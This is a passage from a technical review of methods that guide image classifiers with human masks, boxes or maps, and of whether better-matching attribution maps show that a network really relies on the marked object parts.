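
$B_{nd}$ is 1 if someone marked pixel $d$ of picture $n$ as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the network's probability for class $k$. A picture without annotations has $B_{nd} = 0$ at every pixel, so it adds nothing to the penalty.

Ross and colleagues point out that nobody knows how large the gradients on relevant pixels should be, which makes it hard to reward large ones instead. When the network is already sure of its answer, the gradient can be close to zero even at pixels it uses, as with the wing already so red that more red makes no difference.

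Choosing $\lambda$ is also hard. Researchers usually try several values and keep the one with the best accuracy on held-out pictures. But if those pictures contain the same shortcut as the training set, this favours a network that uses the shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing $\lambda$ until the classification loss and the penalty are about equal. In their tests, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a far larger $\lambda$ reduced the network's accuracy to chance.

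### A beak and a background that agree

A small example shows when such a penalty costs accuracy. Suppose a classifier has to distinguish two species using a beak cue $b$ and a background cue $g$. Each cue is $+1$ when it points to the first species and $-1$ when it points to the second. The classifier adds them up and chooses the first species if the score is positive:

$$s = w_b\, b + w_g\, g$$

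The gradient map has heat $|w_b|$ on the beak and $|w_g|$ on the background.

If the two cues always agree, then $s = (w_b + w_g)\,b$, and only the sum of the weights matters. Weights of 3 and 3 give the same scores as weights of 6 and 0. A penalty on $w_g^2$ can therefore raise the beak's share of the attribution from 0.5 to 1 without reducing accuracy.

Now suppose the beak is out of sight in a fifth of the photographs, so that $b = 0$ there, and is a perfect guide in the rest. The background points to the right species in 90% of photographs, whether or not the beak is visible. With weights of 6 and 2.2, the classifier follows the beak when it can and the background when it can't. Without the background, it has to guess whenever the beak is out of sight:

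$$\text{both cues: } 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.98, \qquad \text{beak only: } 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.90$$

The background now carries information of its own, and removing it costs 8 percentage points.

A milder penalty might shrink $w_g$ from 2.2 to 0.2, which raises the beak's share of the heat from 0.73 to 0.97. The classifier still gives the same answer for every photograph, because the sign of the score never changes. It only becomes less confident when the beak is out of sight, with the probability of its answer falling from 90% to 55%. A better map therefore isn't enough to show that the network's behaviour has changed.

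Ross and colleagues trained a small neural network on 5 by 5 pixel images in which either of two cues was enough to identify the class. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither rule held. Without a penalty, the network always learned the corner rule, but it learned the top-row rule when they penalised gradients at the corners. When they penalised gradients in both places, it did no better than guessing, although the penalty was so large that this accuracy may be misleading.

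Although the two cues were interchangeable, penalising the corners lowered accuracy when there were few training pictures. Ross and colleagues suggest that the top-row rule is harder to learn, since three pixels can differ in 24 ways while four corners can match in only 4. Similarly, a network may need more photographs to learn a beak than a background, even if both are equally informative in the training photographs.

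### Staying inside the box or filling it

Boxes around objects are much cheaper to draw than exact outlines. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, compared four penalties using boxes on PASCAL VOC and COCO, two collections of everyday photographs. Let $A_p$ be the positive attribution at pixel $p$, and $\hat{A}_p$ the same value divided by the map's maximum. $M_p$ is 1 inside the box and 0 outside, and the picture has $P$ pixels. The penalties are

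$$L_{\text{energy}} = -\frac{\sum_p M_p A_p}{\sum_p A_p}, \qquad L_{1} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_p |M_p - \hat{A}_p|$$

$$L_{\text{entropy}} = -\frac{\sum_p M_p \log \hat{A}_p}{\sum_p M_p}, \qquad L_{\text{outside}} = \sum_p (1-M_p)\, \hat{A}_p^2$$

The energy loss is the negative of the mass score, so minimising it increases the share of heat inside the box. The $L_1$ loss measures the distance between the map and the box. The entropy loss rewards heat everywhere inside the box and does not depend on the rest of the picture. The outside loss extends Ross and colleagues' penalty to other kinds of map.

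The small bird from the scoring example fills 40 pixels of a 10 by 10 image, and we assume its box is 8 by 8. The table gives the four losses for maps that spread heat evenly over one region and have none elsewhere. Lower values are better.

| Where the heat is | Energy | $L_1$ | Entropy | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels on the head | −1 | 0.48 | Infinite | 0 |
| The bird | −1 | 0.24 | Infinite | 0 |
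| The whole box | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The whole image | −0.64 | 0.36 | 0 | 36 |

The $L_1$ loss is lowest when the heat fills the box, including its 24 background pixels. It is even lower for heat over the whole image than for heat on the head alone. The entropy loss has the same value for the box and the whole image, so it can't penalise heat on the background. The energy and outside losses let the network use any region inside the box. This helps when the box only roughly outlines the bird, but it also means neither loss favours the beak over the wing.

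The experiments largely agree with this. The energy loss gave the best balance between accuracy and the share of heat in the box, and it also put more of the heat inside the box on the object itself. The $L_1$ loss did best on IoU. All of these results are for whole objects.

The results also depended on the type of network. Rao and colleagues guided pixel-level maps on three versions of ResNet-50. For the standard version, the best share of heat inside the boxes was 55.8%, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 69.0%. A version that makes integrated gradients efficient to compute reached 62.3%, with an F1 of 68.9%. The B-cos version, built so that each class score divides exactly among the pixels, reached 71.7%, with an F1 of 79.4%. It also had the best-localised maps before guidance.

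In most settings, better localisation came with a somewhat lower F1, as in the example with the beak out of sight. An object's surroundings help identify it in the test photographs too, so a network that ignores them has a harder task. There were exceptions, including one model that gained 7.2 points in the share of heat and 1.4 points in F1. But Rao and colleagues selected the best trade-offs from many saved models, so this is closer to a best case than a typical result.

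In medical images, *Learning from the Right Regions* (2026) reports that guidance improved Grad-CAM localisation for all four networks tested, even with a small $\lambda$. Classification improved slightly for three networks and worsened slightly for one. A larger share of heat inside the marked boxes did not necessarily mean that the maps reached more of them, because a map can concentrate on one box and miss another.

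### Exact outlines and competing maps

Yu, Franzen and colleagues (2024), in *Model Guidance via Explanations Turns Image Classifiers into Segmentation Models*, found no clear trade-off with accuracy. They used exact outlines of whole objects and differentiated layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), computing a map for every class in every picture. At each outlined pixel, they trained the map for the correct class $c(p)$ to have the highest value:

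$$L_{\text{map}} = -\sum_p \log \frac{e^{A_{p,c(p)}}}{\sum_k e^{A_{p,k}}}$$

On PASCAL VOC, a ResNet-50's attribution maps reached an average IoU of 39.8% after training with 20 outlined pictures, 50.3% with 100 and 61.5% with 1,464. The model's F1 was 81.6% before guidance and between 80.8% and 82.2% after training with 100 or more outlined pictures.

Yu and colleagues think their two losses work together because the heat in an LRP map adds up to approximately the class score. Reducing the heat in the map for an absent class therefore lowers that class's score, as the classification loss also does. This is plausible, but comparing their results with those of Rao and colleagues doesn't test it, because the two experiments also used different annotations and penalties.

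This loss makes the maps compete for each pixel, while the box penalties apply to each map separately. Competition could in principle separate "beak" from "wing", but only if the masks label those parts. Yu and colleagues used masks that labelled whole objects, so they tested only whether the maps could separate birds from other objects and the background.

### Matching the regions people use

The ClickMe maps come closer to parts, because players painted animals' faces and the useful parts of tools instead of whole objects. Fel and colleagues used these maps as training targets in a method they call the neural harmonizer. It differentiates the plain input gradient $A$ and compares it with the human map $H$ at $N$ levels of detail:

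$$L_{\text{map}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\lVert z(P_i(A))^{+} - z(P_i(H))^{+} \big\rVert_2$$

$P_i$ blurs and shrinks the map more at each level, so a map with heat near the right place can still match at the coarser levels. The function $z$ rescales each map to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so only the pattern matters, not the overall size of the gradients. The plus sign sets negative values to zero, which limits the comparison to pixels that matter more than average.

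This method requires far more human input than drawing boxes. ClickMe's many players covered only part of ImageNet, so for training pictures without a map, Fel and colleagues used only the classification loss. Training took about a day on eight Google TPU cores.

A vision transformer's agreement with held-out ClickMe maps rose from 28.7% to 72.6% of the agreement between people. Players tend to paint near the middle of the picture, but this can't explain the whole gain, since the average ClickMe map scored below the best ordinary network's 38%. Agreement also rose for the three convolutional networks that Fel and colleagues trained, and on the separate Clicktionary maps.

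The transformer also classified 4% more accurately. Fel and colleagues checked that their training recipe alone matched the published accuracy of two of the convolutional networks. Without the same check for the transformer, we can't tell whether the human maps caused all of its improvement.

Of the large experiments on photographs described here, this one gives the best evidence that guidance can move heat onto particular parts. But the maps explain whole classes such as "cardinal". Nobody labelled the painted region as a head, and the method wasn't tested on concepts such as "wing pattern".

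### Penalising only influential regions

In *Where Not to Learn*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the pixel-level map with a search for the regions that support the prediction. They divide each picture into 50 regions and score a set of regions $S$ by keeping only those regions, then by removing them:

$$F(S) = p(y \mid x_S) + 1 - p(y \mid x_{\setminus S})$$

Here $x_S$ shows only the regions in $S$, and $x_{\setminus S}$ shows everything else. If the model gives "cardinal" a probability of 0.7 when it sees only the head, and 0.2 when the head is removed, the head scores 1.5. The search picks the highest-scoring region first, then the region that increases the score most when added to it, and so on.

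Two penalties apply to regions that don't overlap enough with the object's mask. If the top region $v_1$ is one of them, its score $F(\{v_1\})$ is the first penalty. The second penalty covers later regions and depends on how much each one adds:

$$L_{\text{later}} = \sum_{r=2}^{k} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(F(S_r) - F(S_{r-1})\big)\,[\,v_r \text{ is outside the mask}\,]$$

$S_r$ contains the first $r$ regions. During training, the program treats $F(S_{r-1})$ as a constant, so it can reduce the penalty only by lowering $F(S_r)$. A piece of background that adds nothing to the prediction gets no penalty, whereas the $L_1$ loss penalises any heat there.

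This method fixes the ranking of the regions and then differentiates the network's probabilities for the partly hidden pictures, rather than differentiating an attribution map. The search takes a lot of computation, since choosing ten regions out of 50 by simple trial would take 455 comparisons, each with two runs of the network. Chen and colleagues reduce this by searching only at every tenth training step and only for pictures that the network classifies correctly and confidently, and by stopping once the chosen regions are enough. People have to supply an outline of the object.

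### How many annotations, and how exact?

Guidance towards whole objects can work with few human annotations, although *From Attribution to Action* (2025) criticises human masks as too costly to use at scale. With boxes on 25 photographs, 1% of the PASCAL VOC training set, Rao and colleagues increased the share of heat inside the boxes by up to 23.0 points, while F1 fell by 0.3 points. IoU improved by only 1.4 points at most. Boxes on 10% of the photographs gave similar results to boxes on all of them.

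Rao and colleagues also tested inaccurate boxes by enlarging them by up to 50% during training. The energy loss worked almost as well as before, but results with the $L_1$ loss became much worse. The $L_1$ loss trains the model to fill the enlarged box with attribution, whereas the energy loss only discourages attribution outside it.

Ross and colleagues needed about 1,000 annotated pictures, or 5% of their set, to switch their network from the corner rule to the top-row rule. When they included annotated pictures in every training batch, 50 were enough. They also describe a way to start without annotations, which is to train one network, mark the pixels with the largest gradients as irrelevant, and train another network with those marks. An expert can then choose between networks that use different evidence, but still has to know which evidence is right.

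Chest X-rays also make it possible to train with fewer annotations, because organs are in roughly the same place in every picture. In *Attri-Net*, Sun, Woerner and colleagues (2024) merged the boxes from a small number of patients into one rough mask for each disease, then applied that mask to patients without a box. Their network produces a map for each disease and classifies from that map alone. They added the energy loss and measured the share of heat inside the area experts had marked.

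| Dataset and guidance | Heat in the marked area | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, none | 20.7% | 0.873 |
| CheXpert, rough masks | 40.0% | 0.848 |
| VinDr-CXR, none | 7.5% | 0.789 |
| VinDr-CXR, rough masks | 15.6% | 0.773 |
| VinDr-CXR, individual boxes | 20.4% | 0.782 |

On VinDr-CXR, rough masks from 75 patients per disease doubled the share of heat, and individual boxes improved it further with a smaller loss of accuracy. The regions marked here are signs of disease rather than parts of an object. The energy loss was much less effective on the B-cos network that Sun and colleagues tested for comparison, where the share of heat rose from 25.9% to 27.9% on CheXpert and fell from 8.9% to 7.5% on VinDr-CXR. The large gains on everyday photographs therefore don't carry over to every kind of picture.

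Twenty-five boxes may be enough to guide a network towards whole objects because it only has to learn a general preference for objects over backgrounds. Guiding it towards parts needs separate annotations for the beak, the wing and the tail, although marking keypoints would take less work than drawing masks.

Rao and colleagues reduced the computation needed for guidance by applying the penalty to maps from a middle layer, so they didn't have to trace the score all the way back to the pixels. Training was 1.7 times as fast, and the pixel-level maps improved almost as much as when guided directly.

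### Do other attribution methods show the gain?

Most of these studies trained and tested with the same attribution method, so a network might learn to produce good gradient maps without any improvement in the maps from another method. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) raises the related concern that guidance may improve how explanations look but not the decision process behind them.

Chen and colleagues tested for this with the pointing game on photographs from Saliency-Bench, a dataset with outlines of whole objects. They used LIMA, which is the region search from their own training, along with RISE and a gradient-based method (Grad-CAM for the ResNet and a similar method for the two transformers, ViT and CLIP). The table gives averages over three training runs. Ross and colleagues' penalty uses input gradients, so none of the three test methods matches the one used in its training.

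| Network | Training | RISE | Gradient-based | LIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Ordinary | 40.3% | 37.9% | 45.3% |
| | Ross and colleagues | 44.3% | 48.3% | 54.7% |
| | Chen and colleagues | 46.0% | 48.9% | 56.0% |
| ViT | Ordinary | 38.0% | 34.0% | 49.3% |
| | Ross and colleagues | 37.0% | 32.2% | 47.0% |
| | Chen and colleagues | 42.0% | 35.6% | 50.3% |
| CLIP | Ordinary | 24.0% | 33.5% | 45.7% |
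| | Ross and colleagues | 25.3% | 32.5% | 47.0% |
| | Chen and colleagues | 25.3% | 32.9% | 47.3% |

For the ResNet, all three tests show an improvement, so the gain isn't limited to the attribution method used in training. The older penalty did nearly as well as the new one. For the transformers, most differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Chen and colleagues count five improvements in the six tests with methods they hadn't trained on, but only the two for the ResNet are clear.

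The masks may help even without a penalty on the map. Chen and colleagues also trained networks on pictures whose backgrounds they had removed or replaced using the masks. On the same dataset, the ResNet's accuracy was 41.2% with ordinary training, 55.9% with their method, 56.3% with the background sometimes removed and 55.9% with it replaced. So for this network, the masks alone can account for the whole gain. On ImageNet-S, a larger set of outlined photographs, their method beat both alternatives by more than 2 points for the ResNet and the ViT, but not for CLIP.

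They compared these alternatives only on accuracy, so they didn't show whether the maps also improved. *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization* (2026) reports that whether maps improve depends on how training uses the annotation. The same boxes led to very different Grad-CAM maps depending on whether the researchers used them to mask the picture, train an attention branch or route evidence through the network.

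## Does a better match mean the network relies on the part?

A penalty on an attribution map changes what the map measures, which may differ from what the network's output depends on. Guided training can therefore make the map match the part better without making the network rely on that part.

### A small gradient can hide a large dependence

Suppose a classifier scores "cardinal" from two numbers. The first, $x_1$, describes the beak. The second, $x_2$, describes the background and is $+1$ for leaves and $-1$ for water. The score is

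$$f = x_1 + \tanh(5x_2)$$

The function $\tanh$ climbs steeply around zero and levels off near $-1$ and $+1$. In a photograph with leaves, the gradient for the background is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_2} = 5\,(1 - \tanh^2 5) \approx 0.0009$$

The gradient for the beak is 1, so a gradient map puts 99.9% of its heat on the beak. Yet replacing the leaves with water lowers the score by $2\tanh 5$, or almost exactly 2, which is about as much as changing the beak cue from $+1$ to $-1$ lowers it.

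A penalty on the squared background gradient would be less than one millionth here. For $f = x_1 + x_2$, which depends on the background just as much, the penalty would be 1. Training can therefore reduce the penalty to almost zero by making the response to the background steep in the middle and flat at both ends, where the training pictures are. The same saturation hid the contribution of a very red wing. Integrated gradients would reveal the dependence on the background, because with a baseline of zero and $x_1 = 1$ the method attributes equal amounts to the beak and the background.

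Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, propose penalising the largest gradient found anywhere near the picture, instead of the gradient at the picture itself:

$$L_{\text{map}} = \max_{\lVert \xi \rVert \le \epsilon} \big\lVert m \odot \nabla_x f(x + m \odot \xi) \big\rVert$$

The mask $m$ is 1 for irrelevant features, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, so the search changes only those features. If the gradient stays below $\delta$ throughout the search area, changing the irrelevant features by a distance of $\epsilon$ can't move the score by more than $\delta\epsilon$.

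The search has to go far enough to find the large gradient. Starting from leaves ($x_2 = 1$), a search with $\epsilon = 0.5$ finds a gradient of 0.13, while one with $\epsilon = 1$ reaches $x_2 = 0$, where the gradient is 5. Finding the exact maximum is intractable for complex networks, so Ghitu and colleagues approximate it, for instance by trying random changes. They report accuracy about 6 percentage points higher on average than earlier guidance methods, which suggests that penalties at single points leave some of the dependence in place.

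Saturation is only one way to satisfy a penalty on the map. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, found another in networks that judge whether a review is positive. They trained the attention in the network's last layer to fall on the words people had marked. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the attention's agreement with those words rose from 35.6 to 78.6. They also measured agreement using two attribution methods that trace the answer through the whole network. It rose only from 59.0 to 64.5 for one method and fell from 58.5 to 58.4 for the other. The earlier layers could still combine information from other words before it reached the last layer's attention.

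Ferreira and colleagues then forced the penalty to stay low for a map that combines attention from all layers. This time the other methods' agreement rose too, one of them from 59.0 to 87.9, so the network could be made to rely on the marked words. But its F1 score on test reviews fell from 94.4 to 91.1.

### Clothes on photographic backgrounds

For images, the most detailed test of this separation is *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, in which Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel controlled both the evidence and the shortcut. They pasted small pictures of clothing, shoes and bags, in ten categories, onto photographs of animals and vehicles. The network had to name the pasted item. Because they did the pasting themselves, they had an exact mask for every item.

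They then added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the top left corner, a type of background, or a colour cast over the whole picture. In training, the shortcut matched the type of clothing in 50%, 80% or 95% of pictures. In the main test they assigned it at random, so it matched only 10% of the time and a network that relied on it would do badly.

They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch and fine-tuned a vision transformer. Each of their four objectives uses the mask differently:

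| Objective | What training does with the mask |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Adds pictures that show only the clothing, on a plain background |
| Uncertainty | Covers the clothing and rewards equal probabilities for all categories |
| Invariance | Penalises gradient heat outside the clothing |
| Alignment | Rewards a gradient map that resembles the mask |

Sufficiency and uncertainty change the pictures, while invariance and alignment act on the map.

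Dembinsky and colleagues evaluated each network in four ways. They measured accuracy with random shortcuts, and the share of heat on the clothing, which they call importance mass. They also tested how faithful the maps were by deleting pixels. Their fourth measure compares accuracy on pictures that show only the clothing with accuracy on pictures that show only the shortcut:

$$\Phi = A_{\text{clothing}} - A_{\text{shortcut}}$$

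A network that gets 70% right from the clothing alone and 90% from the shortcut alone has $\Phi = -0.2$. This measure doesn't use an attribution map, so a penalty on the map can't improve it merely by changing how the map looks.

The two map penalties raised importance mass by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Sufficiency raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average and usually moved $\Phi$ towards the clothing, though it improved the maps less. Uncertainty was the least reliable. It sometimes made networks worse at using the shortcut, but often made them worse at recognising the clothing too.

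A poor choice of the weight $\lambda$ can't explain why the map penalties improved accuracy so little. For each objective, Dembinsky and colleagues reported the $\lambda$ that gave the highest accuracy with random shortcuts, so the gain of 1.6 points is close to a best case. None of the objectives helped noticeably when the training pictures had no shortcut to correct for.

Maps from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which the training had not used, improved in much the same way as those from the plain gradient. The simple saturation in the first example is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, because integrated gradients would have revealed it. Maps from occlusion and two other methods that hide areas of the picture improved less, and less consistently. These methods measure what happens when the evidence is removed, so their weaker gains are consistent with the small change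 in behaviour.

Dembinsky and colleagues published details mostly for the ResNet. The transformer was more accurate to begin with and had less room to improve, but they drew the same conclusions from it.

### Why a colour cast resists both approaches

Sufficiency worked best against the coloured square and against backgrounds that strongly predicted the clothing. Both are outside the mask, so a picture of the clothing alone doesn't contain them. A colour cast also tints the clothing, so a shirt cut out of a reddish picture is still reddish, and the network can still use the red.

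A map penalty has the same limitation, because the mask restricts where the evidence is but not which property of those pixels the network uses. Invariance penalises heat outside the shirt, but the network can detect the tint in the shirt's own pixels. All the heat could then lie on the shirt, giving a perfect importance mass, even though the answer depended entirely on the colour of the light.

The experiments fit this reasoning. For colour casts, sufficiency lost most of its advantage and its gains became less consistent. Invariance and alignment were more competitive there, but their improvements were also small and inconsistent.

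Bird photographs could have the same problem. If most photographs of one species were taken at dusk, the orange light would fall on the beak as well as the branches. Training the map to stay on the beak would not stop the network from using the light.

### When faithfulness falls as behaviour improves

In several cases, attribution maps became less faithful when the network relied less on a shortcut. When the background matched the clothing in 95% of training pictures, sufficiency made the ResNet more accurate and less dependent on the background, but the faithfulness score fell for all six attribution methods.

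The score comes from deleting pixels in two orders, 5% of the picture at a time. Let $H_i$ be 1 if the network's answer is unchanged after $i$ steps that start with the hottest pixels, and 0 otherwise. $C_i$ is the same for steps that start with the coolest. The score over $n$ steps is

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(C_i - H_i), \qquad w_i = \Big(1 - \frac{i-1}{n}\Big)^3$$

A faithful map should have a high score. The weight $w_i$ shrinks from step to step, so the early steps count most.

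Suppose a network relies only on a coloured square that fills less than 5% of the picture, and the map marks it perfectly. Deleting from the hot end removes the square in the first step and changes the answer, while deleting from the cool end leaves the square until last. With 20 steps, the score is about 5.5, the highest possible. Another network relies on the shirt and also has a perfect map, but its answer changes only after a fifth of the picture has gone. The first three steps then contribute nothing, and the score drops to about 2.9. The second network behaves better and its map is just as accurate, but it scores lower because its evidence is spread over more pixels.

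That may account for part of the fall. Dembinsky and colleagues give another reason, based on a case with the coloured square and all four objectives combined. Accuracy, $\Phi$ and importance mass all improved, but faithfulness fell for every attribution method. They suggest that training shifted the map towards the clothing more than it shifted the network's behaviour. The network still responded somewhat to the square, but the new map no longer marked it. Before guidance, the network was using the wrong evidence, but the map was highly faithful because it correctly marked the square.

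### Earlier warnings from chest X-rays

Researchers had seen similar separations several years earlier. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019), Viviano, Simpson and colleagues trained networks on chest X-rays with a built-in shortcut. In one experiment the networks had to detect an enlarged heart, and 90% of the patients with the condition came from one of two sources. In the other they had to detect pneumonia, and 90% of the patients with pneumonia had been X-rayed from the same direction. The test sets reversed both patterns.

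The masks excluded the edges of the picture in the heart experiment and everything outside the radiologists' boxes in the pneumonia experiment. The table shows the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and the IoU between the mask and the highest-valued pixels of the gradient map. "Shuffled" training scrambles the pixels outside the mask. Activation matching penalises differences between the network's internal features for the original picture and for a scrambled copy. GradMask is a gradient penalty similar to that of Ross and colleagues.

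| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, IoU | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Activation matching | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

For pneumonia, activation matching gave the best classifier, even though its maps matched the boxes slightly less well than those from ordinary training. GradMask gave the best maps, but its classifier did no better than guessing. Ordinary training did worse, with an AUC of 0.20, which means the network was relying on the reversed shortcut. GradMask seems to have reduced the network's reliance on the shortcut without teaching it to recognise pneumonia.

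In the heart experiment, activation matching and GradMask improved both the maps and classification. But shuffled training had the highest average AUC without improving the maps, although its results varied widely between runs.

Guidance could also worsen performance. When the viewing direction did not predict pneumonia, ordinary training reached an AUC of 0.76. Activation matching reduced the AUC to 0.60 and shuffled training reduced it to 0.50, while the two gradient penalties barely changed it.

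Viviano and colleagues found a clear link between maps and generalisation only in artificial pictures, where the network had to count crosses and the shortcut was a box in a corner. The mask marked all the crosses, and the shortcut was always outside it. In the X-rays, traces of the source or the viewing direction may also lie inside the mask, as the colour cast does. The X-ray experiments used small datasets and severe shifts, so they don't rule out a closer link elsewhere. But they do show that the quality of a map is an unreliable sign of how well the network generalises.

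### Random maps that helped as much as human ones

Guidance may also make a network more accurate even if the network uses nothing in the human maps. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, showed this for visual question answering, where a network answers a question about a picture. Such networks tend to learn which answer usually goes with a type of question and ignore the picture. In the VQA-CPv2 dataset, the usual answers differ between training and testing, so networks that do this make mistakes.

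Two methods, HINT and SCR, train the network to respond more to the regions that people consider relevant. Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with inverted maps, which mark the irrelevant regions, and with random ones.

| Maps used in training | HINT, test accuracy | SCR, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Based on human evidence | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Inverted | 48.0% | 49.2% |
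| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn every pass | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The gain of 8 to 9 points did not depend on what the maps showed. Shrestha and colleagues argue that the extra training objective disrupted the network's habitual answers. With HINT and the human maps, training accuracy fell from 84.0% to 73.9%, and test accuracy fell from 64.4% to 61.3% on a dataset whose usual answers are the same in training and testing. They also tried an objective that does not use regions and pushes the scores of all answers, right or wrong, towards zero. Applying it to 1% of the training data gave an accuracy of 48.9%.

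The human maps had some effect on which regions the network used, but not enough. For 70% of HINT's correct answers, the most influential region was still not among the three most relevant ones.

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, reply that such tests are unfair to the methods. The networks usually receive features computed from the picture, and these features often lack the information needed to answer the question. A network can't learn to use a relevant object that is missing from its input. When Reich and Schultz corrected for this, the methods worked much better. That is a good reason not to dismiss guidance altogether, but it doesn't explain why the random maps gave the same gain under the original conditions.

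### Is plausibility a good training target?

The best defence of guidance comes from *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022), which passed the random-map test. It introduced the combination of four objectives that Dembinsky and colleagues later tested one by one. Its main experiments used computer-generated scenes in which the objects needed to answer each question are known exactly. When the usual answers changed at test time, accuracy was 36.8% with ordinary training, 43.8% with VisFIS and 33.3% with VisFIS and random masks, so the content of the masks clearly mattered here.

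Alignment was also the most effective of the four objectives on its own, at 41.6%, compared with 40.9% for sufficiency. This is hard to reconcile with the results on clothing. One possible reason is that these networks receive a feature vector for each detected object instead of pixels, so the map can only distinguish between whole objects. Another is that the masks mark exactly the objects that determine the answer.

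Better accuracy still did not require more plausible maps. On a scale where 100 means perfect rank agreement with the masks, the ordinary network's maps scored 28.8 and the full VisFIS network's maps scored 22.7. Across all networks, Ying and colleagues found hardly any correlation between accuracy and average plausibility.

Ying and colleagues found a stronger relationship between plausibility and accuracy when they looked at individual answers and separated them by how faithful the explanation was. Answers with highly faithful and highly plausible explanations were right about 90% of the time, compared with about 12.5% for answers with faithful but implausible ones. Among unfaithful explanations, plausibility had essentially no relationship with accuracy. They conclude that plausibility is useful only if the explanation is faithful, but acknowledge that these correlations don't establish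 a cause.

This condition makes sense, but it limits the use of plausibility as evidence. Establishing that a map is faithful requires removing or keeping parts of the input and observing the output. Those tests already measure what the network depends on, so the map's agreement with a mask adds less than it seems to. In the same study, measures of whether networks were right for the right reasons didn't help to predict accuracy on shifted data. The correlation with that accuracy was 0.863 using ordinary test accuracy alone and 0.852 after adding three such measures.

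Guidance is easier to justify when the mask marks what causes the label. Dembinsky and colleagues cite research on finding crack tips in materials, where the target for the map came from the physical stress field around the tip instead of a person's idea of what looks relevant. An outline of a bird is weaker guidance because it includes many pixels that don't distinguish one species from another, and it may leave out surroundings that are legitimate evidence.

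Chen and colleagues therefore treat masks as incomplete guidance, and state that overlap with a mask does not prove that the network relies on the marked region. One method they compare trains the map to match the mask directly. For a vision transformer on ImageNet-S, this method raised the pointing game score from 87.0% to 91.3%, while accuracy fell from 79.1% to 70.8%.

An attribution map can warn people about a shortcut because the network was not trained to produce a particular map. Once it is trained to produce maps that cover the bird, heat on the bird is weaker evidence that the network uses the bird. Where possible, it seems wiser to use the masks to change the training pictures than to train on the maps. It also seems wise to keep at least one attribution method, and preferably a test that changes the picture, out of training.

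### From whole objects to parts

None of these image experiments guided a network with masks of parts such as a beak or a wing, so we can't infer from their percentages how much part masks would help. The saturation example does apply to parts, because the mathematics is the same whether $x_2$ describes a background or a bird's head. The colour cast problem also applies, because a wing mask can't exclude a property that the wing shares with the rest of the photograph.

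Object parts are also harder to test than the pasted clothes. The researchers could make the background independent of the clothing at test time, but a real cardinal's head comes with a cardinal's wings. A network that uses the head to make predictions about the wing will usually be right on ordinary test photographs too, so its accuracy would hardly reveal the mistake.

Sufficiency might still help if the network were trained to identify the wing pattern from the wing alone, since it could not use the head as evidence. But it could learn to use the wing when it sees nothing else and still use the head when it sees the whole bird. An attribution map that falls neatly on the wing could not settle whether this happens. One could test it by making synthetic birds with the head of one species and the wings of another, then checking whether the "wing pattern" score changes with the head or the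 wings.

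## What changes when part knowledge is built into the model?

Even with a penalty on the map, the rest of the network can still use the wrong part. Another approach builds the parts into the model, so that it has to divide the bird into parts before it can name the species. The information researchers have supplied ranges from only an assumption that parts are compact to hand-drawn masks for every ImageNet category.

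### Assuming only the geometry of parts

Van der Klis, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *PDiscoNet*, trained a network to discover parts using only class labels and a few geometric assumptions. It compares the feature vector $z_{ij}$ in each grid cell with learned prototypes $p^k$. There is one prototype for each of $K$ parts and one for the background, and all species share them. The prototypes compete for every cell:

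$$a_{ij}^k = \frac{e^{-\lVert z_{ij} - p^k \rVert^2}}{\sum_l e^{-\lVert z_{ij} - p^l \rVert^2}}$$

The values for one cell add up to 1, so the maps of two parts can't both be strong in the same place. For each part, the network averages the features, weighted by that part's map $A^k$, and predicts the species from the result. The final prediction is the average of these predictions.

Three added training terms describe what a part's map should look like:

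$$L_{\text{compact}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \big(\sigma_v^2(A^k) + \sigma_h^2(A^k)\big)$$

$$L_{\text{equiv}} = 1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \cos\big(A^k(X),\, T^{-1}(A^k(T(X)))\big), \qquad L_{\text{pres}} = 1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \max_{b,i,j} \bar{a}_{ij}^k(X_b)$$

The first term penalises the vertical and horizontal spread of the map. The second is for equivariance, meaning that if a transformation $T$ rotates, shifts or rescales the picture $X$, the map should change in the same way. The third uses $\bar{a}$, the map after averaging over neighbouring cells, and requires each part to appear in at least one picture $X_b$ of every training batch. The fourth, which Aniraj and colleagues criticised, pushes the parts' feature vectors to be orthogonal.

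During training, the program also drops whole parts at random. Otherwise it might identify most species from the head alone, and training would not make the other parts informative.

None of these terms refers to named parts. A patch across the border between the head and the wing is compact, moves with the bird and appears in most pictures, so it would satisfy them all. Van der Klis and colleagues therefore compared the discovered parts with labelled ones using the adjusted Rand index, on which 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

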